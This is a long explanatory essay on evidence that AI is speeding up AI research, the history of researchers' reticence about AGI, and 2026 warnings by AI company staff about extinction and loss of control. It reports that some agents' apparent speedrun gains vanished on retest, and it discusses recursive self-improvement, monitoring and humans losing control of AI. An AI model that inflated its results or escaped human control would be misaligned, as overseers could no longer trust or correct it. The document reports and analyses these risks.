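According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks staff gave them in October 2026 that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, notes that OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development.

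A 46% success rate is far too low for agents to run a project alone. If a project needed five such tasks and failures were independent, an agent would complete all five about 2% of the time.

OpenAI had published a first set of figures in September, in a post also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. But over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what they wrote. OpenAI said it now had an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

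These figures are good evidence that AI does research tasks, the first step of the loop, but weaker evidence that the research produces better models sooner. Staff choose which tasks to hand over, so a change in their choices could raise or lower the success rate. In the September study, an AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the unclear cases. Researchers also ran more experiments than ever, but they had much more computing power.

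OpenAI is cautious too. It expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of its researchers' time.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argues more boldly that AI has already automated a major part of AI research. His evidence is that most people at the frontier companies now code entirely through AI. But coding is only one input to research, and a more direct test is whether the models are improving faster.

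To find out whether AI can speed up its own development, METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data, including scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

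The estimate rests largely on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Taken at face value, that guess means the pace would have risen by 20% without AI's help, and AI raised it by a further two-thirds.

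Anthropic did not pay METR for the work, though it provided free use of its models. METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Both facts make the result more credible than a company's own claims. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, but outsiders can't check this because the redactions cover its analysis of bottlenecks.

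The outside data are also more ambiguous. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a steady pace with one jump, at the Mythos model. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models the public has never used.

Staff surveys are a poor way to measure how much AI speeds up work. Anthropic's employees estimated that a preview of Mythos made them about four times as productive. But METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff in May and objected to its sample size, coarse questions and framing. It also noted that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

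Companies have a practical reason to measure this accurately. Anthropic, for example, has set itself thresholds for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already passed the company's early warning threshold.

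### Agents on their own

Agents do much worse when they do research without people. In July 2026, METR (2026) tested them on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The agents started from a record of about 86 seconds. After interviewing two prolific contributors, METR estimated that each further 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour.

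METR then found that the budget at which people became better value than agents was between $0 and $3,000 for the models it tested. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR retested their final programs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements before falling behind people. In most runs, 70% to 90% of the money went on experiments, partly because the set-up was inefficient. This shows how quickly computing power can become the main cost.

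One explanation, proposed in *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, is that any one agent can find only certain kinds of improvement and quickly runs out of them, just as a person without a ladder soon runs out of apples to pick. Spending more money on the same agent then achieves very little. AI progress could still accelerate if each new model can find enough improvements that earlier models couldn't, and the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 is a small sign that new models do find some.

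Unlike the speedrun, most research has no single score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. Those researchers then graded the agents' versions as conference reviewers would. One scored 2 out of 6, a rejection, and the other scored 1, a strong rejection, R&D World reports. The graders criticized weak experiments, unsupported conclusions and impenetrable writing. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders could compare the agents' answers with their own. But Owen (2026) also answers "no" in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, based on early evidence from a different test.

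These failures don't contradict METR's findings at Anthropic. People with capable agents can work much faster even if the agents would do badly alone, because the people choose the questions and throw away the bad results. METR had criticised Anthropic in May for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. But the failures suggest that people are still a bottleneck, which by Amdahl's law limits how far the speed-up can go.

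### Fast progress without a loop

Anthropic's research could be going twice as fast without the loop accelerating. A company that gives all its researchers a good coding agent for the first time gets a boost whether or not the next agent brings another. In Burtsev's model, rapid progress can come from money, computing power or human effort while R stays below 1. R can also rise above 1 well before anyone notices progress speeding up, which is perhaps more worrying.

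Mowshowitz writes that a naive projection puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. These projections assume that the last tasks will be about as easy to automate as the earlier ones. OpenAI's results give some reason to doubt that, since agents are far better at watching training runs than at writing difficult code, and they do little of the planning.

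A direct test would compare the processes used to improve AI systems, not just the systems they produce. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a test that gives an older and a newer version of the improvement process the same starting system and the same budget, then checks which produces the better successor. If the newer version does, the process itself has improved. If its advantage keeps growing over repeated tests, the gains are compounding.

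Chen and colleagues examined 90 papers that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Only 22% ran the full self-improvement loop more than once and checked the results independently. Of the 26 papers that claimed to have improved the improvement process itself, 23 made some relevant comparison, but only four used the same starting system and budget on both sides. Most of the papers therefore show that the final system got better, but not that it got better at improving itself.

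Those papers mostly describe research prototypes, and the frontier companies may know more from their internal data. They could run the same test by having last year's model and this year's model each try to improve the same training code with the same computing power. The test would be expensive, and Anthropic's redactions suggest that a company might not want competitors to see the result.

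## Why researchers once kept quiet about AGI, and the first public warnings

OpenAI now announces a target date for an automated AI researcher, but in the early 2000s even talking about AGI put a computer scientist on the "lunatic fringe". The phrase is Shane Legg's, and the host of Google DeepMind's podcast used it when introducing him. Legg told TIME in 2023 that by the early 2000s he had already decided human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by 2028. Few of his colleagues wanted to hear it, and they had some good reasons.

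### Broken promises

AI researchers had twice lost much of their funding after promising too much. In 1966 a committee of seven scientists gave the US government a very sceptical report on machine translation, and the government dramatically cut funding for it. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council and concluded that no part of the field had achieved the impact its researchers had promised. The British government then stopped supporting AI research at most universities. Researchers call a slump like this an "AI winter".

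By 1984 AI funding had recovered, and people who remembered the last AI winter were nervous. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a discussion of the danger of another one, held at the main American AI conference in 1984. Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which the military's self-driving vehicles fail, the start-ups go under, nobody can get money for "anything connected with AI", and everyone hurriedly renames their research projects, though he didn't think this was very likely. Roger Schank, also of Yale, recalled a colleague telling him a decade earlier that he was promising too much. Schank had answered that he could do it all in ten years, and he admitted to the audience that he hadn't.

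Much of the worst case had come true by the early 1990s. The market for specialised AI computers had collapsed, Japan's big national AI project had ended without reaching its main goals, and many researchers were calling their work "machine learning" or "informatics" instead of AI.

After that, it was safer to work on a narrow problem, such as reading handwriting, than to promise human-level intelligence and risk disappointing people for decades. *Eye on the Prize* (Nilsson, 1995) described how the field had moved from programs with general problem-solving ability to highly specialised ones, though Nilsson thought the general kind would soon return. Nilsson, a veteran of the field, also complained that his colleagues had come to care too much about respectability. He had heard them say "let us not risk losing our respectability". Nick Bostrom quoted the complaint in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*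 and added that researchers still feared being taken for cranks, in a passage that Santilli reproduces on a personal website.

Some of this silence was sensible rather than timid. The people who had predicted human-level AI within a decade or two were wrong, and it is reasonable for scientists to stop making a kind of prediction that keeps failing.

### Films, jokes and job interviews

AGI also sounded like science fiction. At the 1984 panel Mitchell Waldrop, a journalist at *Science*, warned that the public's fears of AI were as strong as its hopes, and suggested that researchers "get out in front of this Frankenstein issue". Researchers mostly avoided it. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He was seriously arguing that the problem was too remote to work on, but students who heard people laugh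 at the comparison would have hesitated to choose the subject for a thesis.

Around the same time, journalists asked Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who would later share the Turing Award, whether AI was dangerous. All three played down the danger. Neural networks had been out of fashion for years and were finally succeeding, so it was an awkward time to ask whether that success might be harmful.

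Legg and Demis Hassabis took the idea to investors instead. Their 2010 business plan was to solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. "And people were quite confused," Hassabis told an audience at Stanford, as McDowell (2026) reports. "But we really meant it." When DeepMind's first game-playing program spent months failing to win a single point at Pong while a couple of million dollars ran out, he wondered whether they were ten or twenty years too early. Working on something nobody respected did mean less competition, and Hassabis told Fortune (2026) that he had expected to have the field to himself for four or five years.

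Legg brought up AGI and its risks in job interviews to see how comfortable candidates were with a subject many people found "completely bonkers". By 2023, according to TIME, a group for AGI enthusiasts inside the company had about 600 members, around a quarter of the staff. Besides keeping people quiet, the taboo separated those who were comfortable discussing AGI from those who weren't, which is one reason AI companies and universities still disagree so much about what is coming.

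A few senior academics did speak up before 2023. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, published a book in 2019 on how to keep control of machines smarter than people. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) treated the book's existence as news because it showed that top scientists now took AI safety seriously, though it was evidence of only one who did. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article drawn from the book, Russell was still arguing against what looked like a majority.

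### Thinking you are the only one

Sceptics may not have been a majority, since people can easily misjudge what most of their own profession believes. In a department of ten researchers, six might privately take AGI seriously, but each will say so only if they think at least half the others agree. Nobody has said anything yet, so each of the six concludes that hardly anyone agrees, and keeps quiet. The four sceptics talk freely, so both a visitor and most of the department would think the department was sceptical.

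Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. It requires both that people hold a view and that they underestimate how many others share it. A field in which everyone really is sceptical will be just as quiet, so we can't tell from silence alone whether researchers are hiding their views. To find out, someone has to ask them what they think and what they think their colleagues think.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, about five months before ChatGPT came out. Researchers said whether they agreed with a series of statements, then guessed what percentage of their colleagues would agree by choosing one of five bands, such as 40–60%. Of the 480 people who finished, 327 had co-authored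 at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. The results cover only those 327, about 5% of all the researchers who met that criterion.

| Statement, shortened | Average guess | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% |
| Recent developments are significant steps toward AGI | 57% | 57% |
| AI could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 57% | 73% |
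| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 37% | 36% |
| Scaled-up versions of existing methods could solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% |
| NLP research will have a good effect on the world in future | 71% | 87% |

Language researchers were split on AGI, and they knew it. The actual figures in the first two rows are not far above the guesses, as they would be if there had been a hidden consensus. There was also no secret majority that feared catastrophe, since only about a third of respondents thought one plausible, and their colleagues guessed that share almost exactly.

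The third row looks more like hidden agreement. Almost three-quarters of respondents thought AI could plausibly transform society, but they underestimated how many of their colleagues agreed by 16 points. However, people who have no idea what their colleagues think will tend to choose the middle band, which pulls the average guess towards 50%. That alone could produce a gap of this size, as Michael and colleagues recognise in their discussion of biases. The largest gap among these statements goes the other way. Respondents thought nearly half their colleagues believed that scaling would solve practically everything, but only 17% did, so in that case people had kept their doubts to themselves.

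The first two rows are weaker evidence that people knew their field, because the same pull towards the middle means that blind guesses would also have averaged near 57%. The match on catastrophe, at 37% and 36%, is better evidence, but even there an average can hide large individual errors. If half the respondents had guessed 10% and the other half 70%, the average would have been 40% even though every guess was badly wrong.

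The survey has other problems, since more than a third of respondents heard about it through Twitter, 58% were from the United States, and the questionnaire deliberately left AGI undefined. Some respondents said all-out nuclear war was far too extreme a comparison and that they would have agreed to something milder, so the 36% probably understates how many were seriously worried. But someone who put the chance of catastrophe at only 1% could also have agreed that it was "plausible". This may be why 23% of respondents both expected NLP to do good and thought a catastrophe plausible.

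None of this shows what researchers privately believed in 2002, when Legg was on the fringe. Perhaps some took AGI seriously but kept quiet, or perhaps nobody did. By 2022, the people who most misjudged language researchers may have been outsiders. In the forum discussion *Survey of NLP Researchers*, one reader admitted to having expected fewer of them to take AGI seriously.

People can also have reason to keep quiet when they know what their colleagues think. If 42% of the field believes AGI should not be a priority, a paper on the subject sent to three randomly chosen reviewers has about an 80% chance of getting at least one who holds that view. Researchers were also under pressure not to sound impressed. Bowman, who later co-wrote the 2022 survey, argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that language researchers were so keen to resist hype that they often made misleading or false claims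 about what the best systems couldn't do.

### Spring 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and within eleven weeks the subject was on front pages.

The first public warning was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks. The signatories, including Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk, asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the labs wouldn't. The institute's 2015 letter had called for more research on safety but hadn't asked companies to stop any of their work.

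Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had together written a well-known critique of language models, replied that the letter dwelt on imaginary future minds and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too short. No leading company paused. Musk founded xAI, with a mission to build AGI, in the same month as the letter, according to Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*.

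Then, at the start of May, Hinton announced that he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company. He had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer did. One reason was that thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn something different and share all of it almost at once, which people can't do. Others had warned about AI before, but Hinton's own research had made the systems possible, and he said he had misjudged them.

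LeCun thought the fear was ridiculous. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who had organised protests there, instead asked where Hinton had been when Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper criticising language models.

Bengio changed his mind at about the same time. He and Hinton had both dismissed Legg's forecast. "Both of them thought I was pretty crazy," Legg said. By the autumn, both expected human-level AI in five to 20 years, TIME reported. Bengio has since said that he had come across the arguments years before but looked the other way, partly because it is painful to think that your life's work might do great harm. No survey could have picked up a concern he was avoiding himself. In June 2023 he defended his new position in a public debate in Toronto, where LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued the other side.

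Legg had always held these views about AGI and said so openly, while Hinton and Bengio say they came to them later. So the experts weren't all finally admitting what they had always believed, as people sometimes suggest. It is worth taking seriously that two eminent researchers changed their minds against their own interests, but LeCun, who had the same training and saw the same models, didn't change his.

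At the end of May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Hassabis. The last three headed the companies closest to AGI, and they were publicly agreeing that their product might contribute to human extinction. The heads of oil or tobacco companies had made no such admission early on.

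The sentence was kept short so that people who disagreed about other issues could sign it. It called for no specific action, and signing it didn't imply despair. Legg signed, according to the online biography *Shane Legg*, and that same year he gave a 70% chance that he and others would solve alignment by 2028. Critics suspected the companies of advertising the power of their products, or of seeking rules that would keep smaller rivals out. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan argued that governments should build institutions to deal with the risks AI already posed, which would also better prepare them for new ones.

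### From a priority to a prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The first 800 or so signers included the AI researchers Hinton, Bengio and Russell, as well as people from outside the field, such as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist.

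Altman and Amodei had signed the 2023 statement but did not sign this one. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) quotes Russell's explanation that investors "are not going to tolerate anyone who has second thoughts about this". He may be right, but there are less cynical reasons to refuse. An executive can think that extinction is a serious risk and that a ban would fail, or would hand the lead to someone less careful. Dean Ball, who had advised the White House on AI, objected that the statement was too vague to turn into policy and did not define superintelligence. The two lists of names do show that it is much easier to call the risk a priority than to agree to stop building the technology.

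### Dropping the word

By then many executives no longer wanted to say "AGI". In January 2025 Altman wrote that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI", but by August he was calling it "not a super-useful term". Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said in April that AGI was three to five years away, and a few months later urged Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. Goldman attributes much of this to GPT-5, which came out that August and disappointed people who had expected a breakthrough.

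Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* gives a longer list of executives playing down AGI. Amodei said he had "always disliked" the term, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, called it "outdated". Marc Benioff of Salesforce described AGI as marketing "hypnosis". Satya Nadella of Microsoft said that AGI as defined in his company's contract with OpenAI would not arrive any time soon. Gizmodo's explanation is that large language models can't achieve AGI.

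Others thought companies were avoiding the term for tactical reasons. Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, accused Altman of confusing the issue to avoid regulation, and told Goldman that it was smarter for companies "to just talk about AGI in private with their investors". OpenAI also had a legal reason to be careful with the term in public. Under its contract with Microsoft as it stood in August 2025, Microsoft would have lost access to some of OpenAI's future technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI.

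The term "AGI" fell out of favor, but the dates people predicted mostly did not move later, which suggests that their expectations had not fallen. Amodei was already avoiding the term when he predicted "powerful AI" by 2027, so we can't infer his forecast from his dislike of the word. OpenAI replaced talk of AGI with a plan for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is hardly less ambitious. Hassabis kept using the term. In May 2026 he told Axios that AGI could arrive in four years or sooner (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026), and by October he was saying two to three years.

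Nadella is the clearest exception, because he made a claim about timing and not just about language. But he was referring to a contractual definition of AGI, which leaked documents put at $100 billion in profits, according to Gizmodo. A system could match people at every cognitive task without earning that much. Altman's views are harder to read. He had said in late 2024 that AGI might come in 2025, and it was reasonable to lose enthusiasm for the term as the year passed without it. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether he also lost enthusiasm for the idea. Greg Brockman, at least, was happy to claim AGI by September 2026.

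## The public statements by AI company staff in 2026

The 2023 extinction statement drew attention mainly because of famous signatories such as Hinton, Altman and Amodei. In the summer of 2026, many lesser-known people who build frontier AI began to speak publicly too. More than a thousand of them signed a cautious joint statement in July, and in September a much smaller group said far more alarming things under their own names.

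### What the July signatories asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* came out at the end of July 2026 with 1,171 signatories, all employees of frontier AI companies. It says the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that if they succeed, AI could improve faster than people can understand or control it. The world might then need more time, it argues, but no company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

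The text doesn't mention extinction or AGI, and it contains no dates or probabilities. The signatories weren't yet asking any company to slow down, but they wanted a pause to be possible later. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause".

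This careful wording probably helped attract senior people from rival companies. Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders signed, including Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed. Other signatories include Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer; and Anca Dragan, Google's head of AI safety.

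A statement that so many people can sign is a poor measure of how worried each of them is. In one of the 76 personal comments below it, Will Yager of Anthropic compared AI to splitting the atom and said the world should take the time to do it right. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed the same statement, described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and said that people must coordinate to slow it down if they are to survive.

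### Common knowledge

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for ways to coordinate. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

Suppose fifty researchers at a company each get an email reporting that forty of them would like AI development to go more slowly. If the other recipients' addresses are hidden, each of the forty learns that most colleagues agree, but not whether those colleagues know it too. Anyone who speaks up may still face silence from people who think they are alone. If all fifty addresses are visible, each researcher also knows that the others have been told, so speaking up is much safer.

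A public list of names can correct people's mistakes about what their colleagues think, as an anonymous survey can, but it also shows who is willing to state those views openly. This matters most when acting alone is risky. A researcher who objects alone may damage their career, and a company that slows down alone may lose customers to a rival. After July, a junior employee at OpenAI who wanted to discuss slowing down could point out that the chief scientist had signed a statement about it.

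However, the list of signatories showed only that they had endorsed the statement. An employee who privately put the chance of extinction at 20% still couldn't tell how many other signatories would say anything similar.

### September, in order

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on Thursday 3 September. Three days later, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, called for "extreme caution". He strongly expected, based on internal results, that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He thought no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. He also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. He didn't estimate the chance of extinction.

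On 8 September, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wondered publicly for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and was "honestly not sure", according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic a few hours later. He was 27 and had worked on pretraining for about three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a series of posts on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to self-improving superintelligence. By his account, those who build AI sincerely think that it might wipe out humanity before the end of the decade, and many senior people who sound measured in the press admit in private that they are afraid.

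Chivers (2026) reports in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* that Coxon thought Anthropic was racing because it believed itself to be the only responsible company, while OpenAI had not grasped the "civilizational stakes". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called Coxon a whistleblower, but he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. His complaint rests on a prediction about what competition would make companies do later, not on any secret he revealed.

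Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon's post about the end of the decade, saying Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, putting the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

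Coxon and Hubinger were talking about different periods. Coxon's "end of the decade" was about four years away, while Hubinger's estimate ran to 2036. Coxon also gave no probability. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) combined the two statements into a warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", which made Hubinger's estimate sound more urgent than it was.

Over the next day, more staff replied. Samuel Marks of Anthropic wrote that AI developers think their technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps within a few years, and that senior employees are generally more concerned than junior ones. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, said the feeling was common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind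 in June, wrote that many researchers there believed they were building something that could kill everyone, and that his job had been to work out how to prevent that.

On Wednesday 9 September, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate. The same day, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee. He wrote that he saw "a meaningful risk" that people would irreversibly lose control of AI very soon, and that if they did, "most people could die". His warning carries some extra weight because, as Goedecke notes in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, he had been the main proponent of the view that AI would take off slowly.

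At the end of the month, the nonprofit Palisade Research released video interviews with current and former AI company staff. In one, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, said the companies were racing "kind of blindfolded" and that nobody could tell whether the result would be a cure for cancer, mass unemployment or everyone's death.

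### Who gave a number

News coverage often treated all of these people as having said the same thing, but their statements differ a great deal:

| Type of statement | Speaker | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| A probability of extinction | Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% within a decade |
| | Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% |
| | Geoffrey Hinton, formerly of Google | 10% is reasonable |
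| Possible extinction or mass death, without a number | Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic | Could kill everyone by the end of the decade |
| | Samuel Marks, Anthropic | Extinction or similar, perhaps within a few years |
| | Paul Christiano, OpenAI Foundation | Most people could die if control is lost |
| | Jason Wolfe, OpenAI | Doesn't know the probability of literal extinction |
| The pace of development | July signatories | The world needs tools for slowing down |
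| | Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | No company can responsibly go at top speed for much longer |
| | Aidan Clark, OpenAI | Unsure whether things are moving too fast |

Wolfe is the only person in the table who openly declined to give a probability. He thought AI could go badly in several ways and that humanity would be lucky to avoid them all at the current "frankly terrifying pace". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) still included him among nine experts "warning it could kill us all very soon". Fortune's *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (2026) quoted an even vaguer statement that the officer made in August. She said the odds of AI wiping out humanity were "not zero", which would be true even if the chance were one in a million.

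The people who gave numbers influenced the public's impression much more than those who didn't. By the time Zeteo copied the posts, Hubinger's had about 40 million views and Wolfe's about half a million. Hubinger posted earlier and may have reached more people for that reason, but anyone following the story would probably have thought that 10% was the general view among AI company staff. Only two current employees in the table gave a probability, and both work on AI safety.

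Hubinger's estimate is also a stronger claim than the 10% answers in surveys of AI researchers. Hubinger gave a similar number for the death of every human within ten years, while most of the risk questions in the 2023 survey set no deadline and all of them included outcomes short of extinction.

The agreement on 10% should carry little weight. It is a round number that nobody has calculated, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* notes that inside AI companies it can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Hinton had previously given a range of 10% to 20%, so he wasn't just copying Hubinger, but all three belong to a community that has discussed such numbers for years.

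### The charge of marketing

Hubinger posted a few weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public at a valuation of about $2 trillion. Many people therefore took the warnings for advertising, reasoning that investors would pay more for shares if they thought the company's product was powerful enough to end the world. As in 2023, critics also suspected the companies of wanting rules that would keep smaller rivals out.

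Jensen Huang of Nvidia made a narrower accusation, saying that people were talking so much about cybersecurity "because the industry is getting ready to launch some products" (Axios, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, 2026). That might explain some of the talk about hacking, but it is hard to see how it explains a resignation. Huang has a financial interest too, since a slowdown would leave Nvidia with unsold chips.

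The best evidence against the marketing theory is that Coxon gave up a stake in Anthropic, which was about to hold one of the largest share offerings ever. Anthropic staff have to stay for six months before they receive any shares, and he left after about four. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he could in theory gain from hype about AI in general, but he had just accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

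Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of surviving. He expected many colleagues would do the same and insisted that they were frightened, not marketing anything. His statement is much weaker evidence than Coxon's resignation, because he gave up nothing by making it. Zeteo asked whether Thomas and his colleagues would really do it once the share offering had made them rich.

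Hubinger kept his job, but his post would be strange as marketing. Hall writes in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that no public relations team would have approved it. A marketing department might well hint that Claude is dangerously powerful, but it is much less likely to add that the company has no plan for controlling what comes next.

These beliefs are also older than the companies. Goedecke, a software writer, finds the extinction scenarios "too silly to credit" but defends the sincerity of the people who believe them. Eliezer Yudkowsky was publishing papers on superintelligence killing everyone by 2008, before any frontier AI company had shares to sell. The AI researcher David Krueger made the same point in testimony recorded on openparliament.ca, calling the idea of a corporate stunt "demonstrably false", though he allowed that chief executives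 may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products.

Some people ask why anyone who believed this would keep working at an AI company. Goedecke answers that many researchers expect someone to build superintelligence whatever they do, and would rather it was someone careful. Many also think an aligned superintelligence is humanity's best hope for long-term survival. This reasoning is convenient for people with well-paid jobs, and Coxon came to reject it, but someone can hold it honestly, so staying in the job is not good evidence of insincerity.

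A company and its staff can also have different motives. Anthropic presents itself to customers and investors as the responsible AI company, so its employees' sincere fears may help it commercially, whether or not anyone planned that. Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* that the New York politician Alex Bores had pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. Those efforts make OpenAI's public calls for restraint less convincing. They also make it less likely that OpenAI secretly wants heavy regulation to keep rivals out, because compulsory audits would have been a step towards that.

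Anthropic plans to warn investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." This gives little support to either side of the debate over AI's dangers, because companies list as many risks as their lawyers can identify in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

### What would tell sincerity from promotion

Evidence can distinguish sincere fear from promotion only if frightened people and promoters would act differently, for example in their willingness to give up money. If dozens of employees left before their shares vested, or gave the shares away, it would be very hard to argue that their statements were marketing.

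Private messages, such as internal ones disclosed in a lawsuit, would be better evidence than public posts or interviews. If the theory is right, staff should sound calmer among themselves than they do in public. Coxon says senior people sound less calm in private. Axios reporters talked to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them "increasingly spooked", but those people knew they were speaking to reporters.

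The timing of the warnings could also help show whether they are sincere. Warnings meant to raise the share price should fade after the shares are sold, while staff who are really afraid should keep warning people even when doing so starts to hurt the business.

The warnings could be sincere and still be wrong. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was only months away from runaway self-improvement. That engineer may have been sincere. Knowing whether the warnings are marketing would help establish whether informed people really believe them, but not whether they are correct.

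### Why a wave of posts is not a survey

If ten of an AI company's 2,000 technical staff post that they fear extinction, the posts don't show whether 20 people there are afraid or 1,800. Survey researchers try to get answers from everyone on a list, including the bored and the unworried. On X, people choose whether to speak, and someone who thinks the danger is small has little reason to say so on the day a colleague resigns.

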